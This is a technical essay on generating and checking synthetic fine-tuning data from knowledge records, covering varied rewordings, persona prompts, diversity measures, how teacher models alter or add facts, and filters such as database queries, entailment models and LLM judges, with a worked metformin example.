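A student model can memorise a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

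With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6% correctly. Shuffling the sentences helped at least as much as rewording them. Accuracy was 41% with five rewordings in a fixed order and 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences.

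To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, a classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had learned to produce the employer after that person's birth date, birthplace and university, so the name alone in a question wasn't enough for it to recall the employer. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, a classifier could identify the employer almost as soon as the name had appeared.

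Allen-Zhu and Li found an exception when they mixed the questions into the first stage of training. Models with only one biography per person then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions they had never seen. Dialogues are already questions and answers, so they may avoid the worst of the problem. But these models were tiny and knew nothing except the biographies.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, provide evidence much closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that the metal zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated the fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions, a consequence of the fact in a particular situation and a contrast with common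 knowledge. They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

After repetitive training, the models' answers often contained the fact but didn't answer the question. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were right, compared with 3 to 4 points after varied training. More repetition did not produce consistent improvement. Training on 24 different ways of asking for the fact cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though these examples didn't spell out the fact's consequences. Rewording alone can therefore help a student apply a fact, which is encouraging for anyone with a strict template.

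Varied training also protected older facts. When O'Neill and colleagues taught models twenty facts one after another, the models could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts if all the training was repetitive, and 46% if it was varied. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. A developer who updates a model every month with a few stock sentences could therefore damage what it had learned from good data.

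Explaining the same content in different ways may teach a model more than paraphrasing it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued the pretraining of OLMo-2 models on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in the models' earlier training data. They compared paraphrases with textbook chapters, blog posts and forum-style questions and answers on the same content, keeping the number of tokens equal. In the setup closest to real pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on multiple-choice questions about stated facts after training on the originals and nine paraphrases of each, and 42.3% after training on only the other formats. On questions that required inference, the scores were 41.7% and 50.9%. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little, so very small students may benefit less.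 The strength of the rewriting model made little difference.

A single triple has too little information for a textbook chapter, so these formats are safest for full records or groups of facts like GraphGen's.

There is no agreed number of rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li used five. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites their result but uses 200 to 300 short texts per entity, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, to imitate how facts appear in real text. For a knowledge base with 10,000 records, that would mean at least two million texts.

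### Getting different wordings

A popular way to vary questions is to give the teacher a *persona*, a description of the person asking. Short descriptions seem to be enough. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, found that personas made the vocabulary more varied, especially with larger models, but that adding fine detail to them made no noticeable difference. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports a similar result for opinions. Across seven models, most of the gain came from adding any persona, and using more personas widened the range of opinions further than using richer ones. About forty short personas, such as "a patient's daughter" or "a night-shift nurse", should therefore be more useful than five detailed biographies.

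Style instructions vary the form of the text. *KItCAT* (2026) adopts its paraphrasing prompts from earlier work. They specify nine styles, and all of them forbid removing, altering or adding facts.

Another option is to have a second model reword the first one's questions. Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, did this for questions that GPT-4.1 had written from the knowledge graph Wikidata. They checked the test questions by giving GPT-4o-mini each reworded question with the facts needed to answer it, and required two correct answers out of two. Of 1,630 questions, 1,575 passed in the new wording. Another 47 passed only in the original wording, which suggests that rewording had spoiled about 3% of them. The remaining eight failed in both. This check probably misses some damage, because a model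 given the right facts can guess what a slightly garbled question means.

Raising the *temperature* is the easiest method, but also the riskiest, because it can change numbers as well as wording. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the teacher is about to write the eGFR limit and gives "30" a probability of 90% and "45" a probability of 10%, it writes "45" one time in ten at a temperature of 1 and one time in four at a temperature of 2. In *PARAN* (2025), a system for answering food-delivery reviews, higher temperatures generally made the wording more varied but less precise. A higher temperature doesn't always add variety, either. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), one model answered survey questions in the role of different people, and its answers stayed too uniform even at high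 temperatures. In GraphGen, Chen and colleagues use a temperature of 1 for rewording descriptions and 0 for everything else the teacher writes.

### Models repeat themselves

Without such measures, models tend to give much the same answer repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, they mostly wrote that it was a river. Using several teachers may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

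Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the evidence is weaker than it looks. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original study also has no human answers for comparison, and 50 people might well compare time to a river often too. But Schaeffer and colleagues still found the effect. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and 80.5% of 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models compared time to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity.

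For dialogue data, a program can choose the person's age, their reason for asking and the style at random, and put them in the prompt. A developer shouldn't leave this variety to the teacher, which may well return the same middle-aged office worker if asked a thousand times to invent someone with diabetes.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety count words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines *Distinct-n* as the number of different sequences of *n* words divided by the total number of such sequences. "Can I take metformin" and "Can I take aspirin" together contain six pairs of adjacent words, and four of those pairs are different, so their Distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Long texts score lower because they reuse common phrases, so a corrected version adjusts for length. *Self-BLEU* measures how much each text overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more variety.

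Other measures compare sentence structure or embeddings, usually by averaging the distance between texts. A developer can also delete one of any two texts whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared embeddings and looked for shared runs of ten words to remove questions that resembled those in public tests.

None of these measures distinguishes useful variation from error. "Metformin is contraindicated below 30" and "metformin is contraindicated above 30" share almost all their words and probably have very similar embeddings, so a filter might keep only one, regardless of which is true. An invented drug name counts as new vocabulary and raises Distinct-2. Length can also distort the results. GraphGen's answers scored 75.8 on a measure of varied vocabulary, against 47.6 for the next best method, but they were nearly twice as long, and Chen and colleagues link the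 high score to length.

Optimising for a diversity measure can also raise the score without making the data more diverse. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses some diversity measures to guide generation and keeps the rest for judging the result, which is a sensible precaution.

### When variety costs accuracy

The crudest way to vary questions is to fill a template with random combinations. For example, "What dose of [drug] should I take for [condition]?" gives 10,000 questions with 100 drugs and 100 conditions, but if each drug treats three of the conditions, only 300 make sense. The other 97% ask about treatments that don't exist, such as metformin for tuberculosis, and a helpful teacher model may invent a dose. A study-abroad dataset also contains invented degree programmes.

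Drawing the combinations from links in the graph avoids most of this. Cattaneo and colleagues also have the model write a database query with each question. A program runs the query on a recent copy of Wikidata and drops questions that rest on outdated facts. They also rule out circular questions, which contain their own answer and made up 9.4% of the test questions in another recent dataset. They cite an estimate that only 30% to 60% of the questions in widely used benchmarks of this kind are factually correct, so such checks are overdue. Questions with a false premise can still be useful if the answer corrects it, but the developer has to know that the premise is false, and a missing link may only mean that the graph is incomplete.

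The best experiment on both variety and accuracy used car searches. Ventirozos and colleagues had six models turn sets of filters into 118,098 written queries, using nine prompts. For each prompt, they trained a small model on the resulting queries to recover the filters, then tested it on 1,214 queries written by people. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of recovered filters that were correct with the share of correct filters that were recovered. To look for errors, they took the 927 queries, out of 9,000 synthetic ones, for which none of the trained models recovered the filters perfectly, and had three strong models judge whether each query still matched its filters.

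| Added to the plain prompt | F1 on human queries | Unreadable queries judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 | 32% |
| Personality traits | 78.0 | 28% |
| Vague adjectives ("reliable", "decent") | 77.7 | 33% |
| Sentence forms (noun phrases, commands and so on) | 76.9 | 38% |
| Personality and adjectives | 79.4 | 37% |
| All three | 79.6 | 42% |
| British demographic profile | 79.2 | 37% |

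Every kind of variety improved the trained model, but the drawbacks differed. Varying sentence forms raised Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU diversity the most and helped F1 the least. It also made the queries more like real ones, which average under five words, but did so by dropping small words such as "under" and "within" that show whether £5,000 is a minimum or a maximum. Adding personality traits made the queries longer and chattier, kept those small words and produced the lowest share of unfaithful queries. Combining sentence forms, personality traits and adjectives gave the best F1 but the highest share of unfaithful queries, and its F1 lead over personality and adjectives was too small to be meaningful.

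These percentages come only from the hardest queries, and the judges were too strict. One of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with 24 of the 40 that the judges had flagged. The method also can't detect an error so regular that the trained models learned it. But the types of error are clear enough. Most of the errors dropped a condition, and a few reversed one, as when a minimum price of £500 became "under £500".

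Details from some personas also ended up in the facts. A search for a Volvo with no location or price limit became a request for the cheapest one "within 30 miles of Doncaster", because the persona lived there and liked bargains. In a medical dialogue, an added detail like this could make the answer wrong. If the persona mentions that he drinks heavily and then asks about metformin, the safe answer changes, because heavy drinking raises the risk of lactic acidosis. The triple contains nothing about alcohol, so a teacher that follows it will give him the wrong advice.

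## What happens to a fact when a model rewrites it?

In the car-search experiment, some queries lost a condition, a few reversed one, and one acquired a 30-mile limit around Doncaster. Comparing a dialogue with its source record turns up the same kinds of change. Each claim can have one of five outcomes:

- *Kept*: the dialogue states the fact with the same meaning, perhaps in different words.
- *Altered*: the dialogue conflicts with the record, for example by giving a different number or drug.
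- *Dropped*: the record has a fact, or a condition attached to a fact, that the dialogue leaves out.
- *Made more or less certain*: the fact is there, but "contraindicated" has become "best avoided", or "may cause" has become "causes".
- *Added*: the dialogue makes a factual claim on which the record has nothing either way.

Researchers in *data-to-text generation*, the task of turning tables, graphs and other structured data into prose, have names for two of these. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an altered claim an intrinsic hallucination and an added claim an extrinsic one. Its example of an altered claim is a text that gives a team's record as 18–4 when the data lists five losses.

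### Splitting a text into claims

One sentence can have several outcomes at once, so a checker first splits the text into single claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. The assistant's first answer to the woman with an eGFR of 26 makes three claims:

1. Doctors do not give metformin when the eGFR is below 30.
2. Metformin is unsuitable for a patient with an eGFR of 26.
3. Metformin could cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in this patient.

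The model keeps the first. The second follows from the first by simple arithmetic, so it is reasonable to count it as kept too. The model adds the third.

Splitting a fact too finely creates errors. For example, "Doctors do not give metformin" is false without its condition, so the condition has to stay attached. Words like "usually" and "could" also have to stay, or the checker will miss changes in certainty.

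Questions need splitting too, because a badly worded question can make a correct answer false. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had a model merge each question and answer into one statement, then break the statement into triples. This method would expose the error in the earlier exchange about taking a lower dose of metformin, because the merged statement is false.

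The comparison also has to run in both directions, because looking up each claim in the dialogue won't reveal facts that the model left out. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, write the data out as simple sentences and test whether they support the text, which reveals added and altered claims. They then test whether the text supports the data, which reveals dropped facts.

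Splitting a text into claims does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detection methods on four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) when it judged whole summaries with its best prompt, and 73.0% when it judged them claim by claim. The prompts differed, which may explain some of the gap. But a developer repairing a dialogue needs to know which claim is wrong, which a verdict on the whole text doesn't show.

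### Five rewrites of the metformin record

Suppose a user asks who should not take metformin, and the teacher has only the triple with the limit of 30.

| Teacher's answer | Outcome | Who could be misled |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctors don't prescribe it if your eGFR is below 30." | Kept | Nobody, about the limit itself |
| "People with kidney problems can't take it." | Threshold dropped | Someone with an eGFR of 70, who may give up a drug that is safe for them |
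| "Doctors don't prescribe it if your eGFR is below 15." | Altered | Someone with an eGFR of 26, who may think the drug is safe |
| "Doctors don't prescribe it if your eGFR is below 30. Otherwise, take it with meals to avoid an upset stomach." | Kept, with a true claim added | Nobody |
| "Doctors don't prescribe it if your eGFR is below 30. Otherwise, if you miss a dose, take two next time." | Kept, with a false claim added | Anyone who forgets a tablet and then takes a double dose |

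The "kidney problems" answer is the hardest to classify. The teacher dropped the number, which left a claim that is false and broader than the one in the record, so the fact could just as fairly be called altered. Leaving out a condition has the same effect as changing the fact, even if it can sound like a milder fault.

Changing how certain a fact sounds can cause harm even when the number stays the same. If the answer were "Doctors prefer to avoid it below 30", the woman with an eGFR of 26 might reasonably ask her doctor to make an exception.

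A checker who has only the triple cannot tell the last two answers apart, and can accept both, reject both or find another source.

### Tidying up engineers' answers

Leaving the source's wording alone would be safer, since a rewrite can go wrong in so many ways, but a chip-design project at IBM shows why developers often rewrite it anyway. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (Shi, Kazda and colleagues, 2025) describes work on an assistant for engineers who use chip-design software. The company had an internal forum where engineers asked questions and experts replied. Of 749 posts, the researchers kept the 405 that had a marked best answer consisting of more than a link.

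The experts had written each answer to a single colleague, with openings like "Hi John, to answer your question". A student model trained on that text could learn to address other people as John. So the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 improve each answer's grammar, clarity and coherence. They prompted it to preserve the meaning and remove "irrelevant personal references such as names or greetings".

Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 305 of the tidied pairs, giving it ten passages from company documents with each question. On the other 100 questions, its BERTScore, which uses word embeddings to measure how similar its answers are to the expected ones, rose from 79.8 to 84.3. But DeepSeek-V3 had tidied the expected answers too, so some of the gain may come from learning DeepSeek's style. They do not report checking the tidied answers against the originals.

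Tidying an answer can easily remove information that matters. Suppose an expert wrote, "Hi John, since you're still on last year's release, I think you need the old flag." John's name is irrelevant, but the advice depends on his software version, and "I think" shows that the expert isn't sure. A model instructed to cut personal references and write clearly might produce "Use the old flag," which reads better but drops the condition and sounds more certain. The prompt also has slots only for the question and the answer, so if a colleague corrected the answer in a comment underneath, the correction probably never reached DeepSeek-V3.

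### How often rewriting goes wrong

On short records, current strong models make fewer errors than the models of 2023 and 2024. How many fewer is much less clear, because the tests use different data, prompts and definitions of an error.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 study of several open models with 7 billion parameters, in which between 76% and 86% of the texts the models wrote from structured data contained at least one error. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same five kinds of data and used GPT-5.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors per text on short Wikidata entries, 0.37 on ice hockey games, 0.53 on charts, 0.76 on weather forecasts and 1.05 on phone specifications. An average of 0.12 means that at most 12% of the Wikidata texts had an error, far fewer than in the 2024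 study, though GPT-4.1 is also a much more powerful model than those tested then. The phone average is above 1, so every phone text could have had an error.

Tamber and colleagues had older and newer models each write overviews of the same 150 businesses from structured records. Another model, guided by human-annotated examples, checked the overviews for unsupported or contradictory content.

| Model | Overviews with an error |
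|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% |

The best newer models did much better, but GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-3.5, the model behind DISC-MedLLM's data, so a developer can't assume that a newer teacher is more faithful. The researchers had removed records that every model in an earlier group handled without error, so these error rates are probably higher than on ordinary records.

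The test closest to rewriting a knowledge base is the one by Kochelka and colleagues. Nine open models turned sets of one to nine triples into a sentence or two in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The prompt was strict. It told the models to use only the triples, omit nothing, infer nothing and preserve every number. Two other models judged the results. These are the error rates for triples that the writing model itself considered true:

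| Error | Large models, judged by Kimi K3 | Large models, judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro | Small models, judged by Kimi K3 | Small models, judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim added | 0.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 13.0% |
| Fact dropped | 0.3% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| Relation reversed | 0.4% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Wrong relation | 0.7% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The two judges nearly agree about reversed and wrong relations, both kinds of alteration, but their figures for additions differ by a factor of four or five. Kimi K3's scores were closer to those of human annotators, so its lower figures are more credible, but it was also more lenient than the annotators and may have missed some errors. People also find additions hard to judge. Song and colleagues' three annotators agreed well on which facts were incorrect, but much less on which claims the data could not settle.

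Kochelka and colleagues also swapped real names, dates and places to make false triples, to see whether models would silently correct them. Models sometimes did, as when Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the right year. But Kimi K3's faithfulness scores for false triples were only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. An extra instruction to treat every triple as authoritative made almost no difference overall. Similar wording did help in the OMNIA experiment, probably because its basic prompt had no strict rules.

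Longer sources are harder to summarise faithfully. Vectara, a software firm that sells tools for detecting and correcting these errors, asked models to summarise more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, without inferring anything or using their own knowledge. Its detector flagged 3.3% of summaries by the best-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with more than 10% each for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 13.6% for the then newly released Gemini 3 Pro. According to this one detector, some of the most capable models in late 2025 were among the less faithful summarisers.

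None of these tests has a separate category for changes in certainty, so they give no rate for them. They also cover only plain descriptions and summaries. Error rates are probably higher in dialogues, which give the teacher more room to invent.

### Why teachers add claims

A minimum length, like the one in the DISC-MedLLM prompt, makes the teacher pad out a short record, and each addition increases the risk of error. If the teacher adds five claims per dialogue and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, about 23% of the dialogues will contain at least one false addition, even if every fact from the record is correct.

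*Friendliness* adds claims because reassurance often includes factual statements. Telling someone who can't take metformin "Don't worry, there are other tablets that work just as well" is kind, but it is also a claim about how well other drugs work. A checker may overlook the claim because it sounds like politeness.

Asking the teacher for *completeness* can mean asking it to include every fact in the record, which should reduce omissions. It can also mean asking for a full answer to the user's question, which requires the teacher to supply whatever the record lacks. Shi and colleagues' second prompt, which has DeepSeek-V3 write questions and answers from technical documents, mixes the two. It bans information from outside the document but invites the model to "explain any nuanced details or connections between concepts". If the document does not explain a connection, the model can explain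 it only by adding outside information.

A model told to add nothing may still add facts when it is also told to write good prose. In *InvertiTune*, Faez, Tahaei and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 write texts from Wikidata triples, with instructions to include everything, add nothing and sound natural and informative. Their printed example starts from 14 triples about King Ladislaus I of Hungary and the cathedral where he is buried, which is dedicated to Mary. The text calls Ladislaus a prominent historical figure and Mary a central figure in Christian tradition. Both descriptions are true and helpful to a reader, but they aren't in the triples. The text also gives Mary and Joseph the same language, Imperial Aramaic, which makes the sentence neater but changes a fact, because Joseph's triple has only "Aramaic".

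None of these researchers varied length or tone while holding everything else constant, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Forbidding additions or marking them

Some additions are useful. The warning about lactic acid, for example, gives the woman a reason to take the limit seriously. The annotators of one of Tamber and colleagues' datasets labelled an addition "benign" if the source did not contain the claim but general knowledge supported it. The worst fault was a benign addition in 84 of the 750 summaries and a contradictory or unsupported claim in 396. The source articles were chosen to be difficult, but the ratio still doesn't justify trusting additions in general.

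The record is no longer evidence for the claim, even if the claim is true. A developer can correct a wrong record and regenerate its dialogues. But if the teacher has added a false tip about missed doses to 400 dialogues, the developer has no record to correct and no list of the dialogues that contain the tip.

One remedy is to forbid additions, as the strict metformin template does. But a ban makes answers curt and does not always work, as the Ladislaus text shows. Training the teacher to write from structured data can also help. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 40,000 knowledge graphs paired with human-written descriptions. The model's errors per text fell from 0.45 to 0.09 on Wikidata entries and from 0.63 to 0.02 on ice hockey, but rose from 0.49 to 0.65 on phone specifications.

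The other remedy is to *mark additions*. The teacher may explain and advise, but it must tag every claim that goes beyond the record. A program collects the tagged claims and merges duplicates, so a pharmacist can check the advice about meals once instead of 400 times. The program then deletes the false claims and removes the remaining tags before training. This keeps the useful explanations, but it depends on the teacher recognising its own additions, and models are not good at recognising additions even in other models' text. When Tamber and colleagues had o3-mini sort summaries into three classes, it identified only 10 of the 84 with benign additions and classed 51 as fully consistent with the source. Someone therefore still has to compare the untagged claims with the record.

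Forbidding additions is better for a developer who has nobody to check the tagged claims, because a tag alone doesn't correct a false claim. If an expert is available, the teacher could write the dialogue under the same ban and list suggested additions in a separate field. The expert would then move the good ones into the record for the next batch.

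## What can automatic checks establish?

A developer with 50,000 dialogues cannot read them all, so programs and other models do most of the checking. Some checks only test whether a file is valid, and others test whether a claim agrees with the record or is true, but a bad dialogue can pass any of them.

### Format and duplicates

A format check confirms that each dialogue is valid JSON, has text in every field and alternates between the two speakers. A duplicate check compares wording or embeddings and deletes near-copies. Both are worth running because they take little compute and broken files waste training time. Neither tests whether the content is true, so a dialogue can pass both and still give wrong advice, such as telling a patient with an eGFR of 26 to take metformin.

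*Accurate RAG* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for building question-answering systems, adds a slightly stronger test. A model writes questions about a passage, then tries to answer each one from the same passage, and a program removes the questions left without an answer. This removes some questions that the passage cannot answer, but a question stays in if the model makes up an answer instead of leaving a blank.

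### Matching the answer to the record

The simplest check on content searches the dialogue for the recorded answer. For the metformin triple, a program could look for "metformin", "eGFR" and "30". It would reject a dialogue that gave the limit as 15, but it would accept "metformin is safe when your eGFR is below 30", which contains all three terms but reverses the recorded fact.

Matching also rejects correct answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found a test question about what the Australian dollar is called. Its recorded answer is "AUD", so an exact match marks "Australian dollar" as wrong. On their own set of questions, GPT-4.1 scored 47% by exact match. The score rose to 57% when GPT-4o-mini rechecked the rejected answers and accepted those with the same meaning as the recorded answer.

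Developers can make the match less strict by using a model from the start. Nguyen and colleagues prompt the model to accept any answer that includes all the key facts of the reference, even if it adds context. That is reasonable for scoring a finished system, but as a filter for training data, it could pass the dialogue that gives the right kidney limit and then recommends a double dose after a missed one.

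### Making the database return the answer

A stricter method is to express the question as a database query and see whether the database gives the same answer. Cattaneo and colleagues, whose question-writing method came up earlier, do this in four steps:

1. A program samples a connected piece of the knowledge graph, typically 20 to 100 links.
2. A model writes a question about it and lists the answer, the triples needed and the entities named in the question. It also writes the question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs.
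3. The program runs the query on the whole graph and discards the item unless the results include the model's answer.
4. Another query collects every triple that fits the pattern. The program discards the item if any of the triples or entities that the model listed are missing.

Only about 10% to 25% of the candidates reach the final dataset. Some of the rest relied on outdated facts, but many presumably had a wrong answer or query, and most would have passed a format check.

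Zhang and colleagues built a similar system, KGQAGen, that is more lenient when a query fails the check. The query must return exactly the model's set of answers, but if it doesn't, GPT-4o-mini can rewrite it up to three times, and the system keeps the item if a new version returns those answers. It kept 10,787 of 15,451 items. Rewriting can save a good question that had a faulty query, but it can also produce a query that returns the model's wrong answer and no longer matches the question. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of the kept items by hand and found 289 (96%) correct.

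Zhang and colleagues also checked 60 questions from Dynamic-KGQA, an earlier dataset whose developers had a model judge the reasoning but did not run a query. Only 45% were correct. The query can't explain the whole gap between the two datasets, because they used different graphs and models, and Zhang and colleagues were assessing their own dataset in one case. But the gap is about 50 percentage points, and it would be surprising if the query contributed little to it.

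The main error that automatic checks miss is a mismatch between the question and its query. The earlier question about when to take a lower dose of metformin would pass if its query looked up when the drug is contraindicated, because the database would return the stated answer, "eGFR below 30". Cattaneo and colleagues had two people compare the question with the query for each of 150 items. Both people found at least a rough match for 92% of the items, and they never both found a clear mismatch. The researchers had deliberately included many rare and complicated question types, so ordinary questions may match their queries more often.

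A query tests only the value it looks up, so it can confirm a seed pair before the teacher turns it into a dialogue, but it can't check the reassurance, explanations and advice the teacher adds.

### Support and contradiction

An *entailment model*, often a small one, is trained to classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. If the record is written out as sentences, the model can check each claim in a dialogue against it.

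The developer has to decide whether to keep claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. KG-SFT deletes only contradictions, so it keeps these claims. Requiring support would remove them, including the true warning about lactic acid.

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, separate these cases by asking two questions about each statement. Their system, CHECK, uses an LLM judge and a clinical database. The judge decides whether the database supports the statement, and then decides separately whether it contradicts it. Here is how that would work for metformin:

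| Supported? | Contradicted? | CHECK's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact | "Doctors don't give it below 30" |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | "It's safe at an eGFR of 26" |
| No | No | Coverage gap | "Take it with meals" |
| Yes | Yes | Judgment error | "The limit is 30", when one field has 30 and another has 45 |

"Coverage gap" is the right label for most added claims, because the database can't confirm or refute them. The "judgment error" label is also useful because it can reveal contradictions in the database.

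Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. When Llama had only the trial's title, the judge labelled 31% of the answers hallucinations and 29% coverage gaps. When it had a structured summary of the trial, the rates fell to 0.3% and 2%. This strongly supports giving a model the facts before it writes. However, the judge was also Llama 3.3 70B. If the model misread a summary when answering and misread the database in the same way when judging, it would label the wrong answer a fact.

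### Trying again until the answer matches

When a question already has a gold label, the developer can have the teacher keep trying until its answer matches the label. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) used this method, *gold-label resampling*, to build training data for medical models. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote an answer at a temperature of 0.7, and a program extracted the final choice and compared it with the gold label. If they differed, the teacher tried again, up to eight attempts in total.

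Checking the final answer against the label removes explanations that end in the wrong answer, but it reveals little about the explanations that remain. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 75% chance of being wrong on each attempt, so its chance of being wrong eight times in a row is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. It will therefore match the label at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, and the dataset will then include whatever reasoning came with the lucky guess.

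Suppose a good teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses at the other 20. With one attempt per question, about 85 explanations pass, and 5 of them (6%) are lucky guesses. With eight attempts, about 98 pass, and 18 of them (18%) are lucky guesses. All 13 extra explanations come from questions the teacher guessed at.

Resampling does even more harm when the label is wrong. If a teacher gives the true answer 90% of the time and the wrong label 10% of the time, it will give the wrong label at least once in eight attempts on 57% of such questions. In those cases, the program discards any correct explanations and keeps one that supports the wrong label.

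A developer can reduce both problems by recording how many attempts each item took. An explanation that matched the label on the first attempt is more trustworthy than one that matched on the seventh, which someone should review or delete. If the question is synthetic, the label may also come from the teacher, in which case a match shows only that the teacher is consistent.

### How many errors a filter leaves

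An LLM judge is the most flexible of these checks. It can recognise a paraphrase, read the question and answer together, and use its own knowledge to assess claims that the record doesn't cover. The benefit depends on how many bad dialogues it catches and how many good ones it rejects. If *e* is the share of dialogues with an error before filtering, *c* the share of those that the judge catches and *f* the share of good dialogues that it wrongly rejects, the error rate afterwards is

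$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The top line is the bad dialogues that get through, and the bottom line is everything that gets through.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 dialogues contain an error. If the judge catches 80% of the bad dialogues and rejects 5% of the good ones, 200 bad and 8,550 good dialogues remain, an error rate of 2.3%. If the judge shares the teacher's misconceptions and catches only 30% of the bad dialogues, 700 remain, and the error rate is 7.6%. In both cases the developer would see a smaller dataset and a long list of rejected dialogues, and might well think the filter had worked.

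Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the resulting increase in accuracy the "verifier gain". In this example, the gain is 7.7 percentage points when the judge catches 80% of the errors and 2.4 when it catches 30%. They recommend this measure over the judge's own accuracy, which can be high even when filtering achieves little. If 10% of dialogues are bad, a judge that accepts every dialogue is 90% accurate but removes none of the bad ones.

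Adding another judge helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose a second judge checks the 8,750 surviving dialogues, and it also catches 80% of bad dialogues and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, 40 bad dialogues remain and the error rate falls to 0.5%. If it misses the same 200 bad dialogues as the first judge, the error rate rises slightly to 2.4%, because it has removed only good dialogues.

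The developer can't read these rates off the judge's output. Someone has to check a sample by hand, including dialogues that the judge accepted.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models share errors far more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

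Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even across companies. A developer who pairs the best available teacher with a competitor's best judge may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The model acting as judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially some from the same company. It also lowered the scores of stronger models by marking their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. If a judge weaker than the teacher is used as a filter, it could reject correct dialogues about difficult facts, which may be the most useful ones for training the student.

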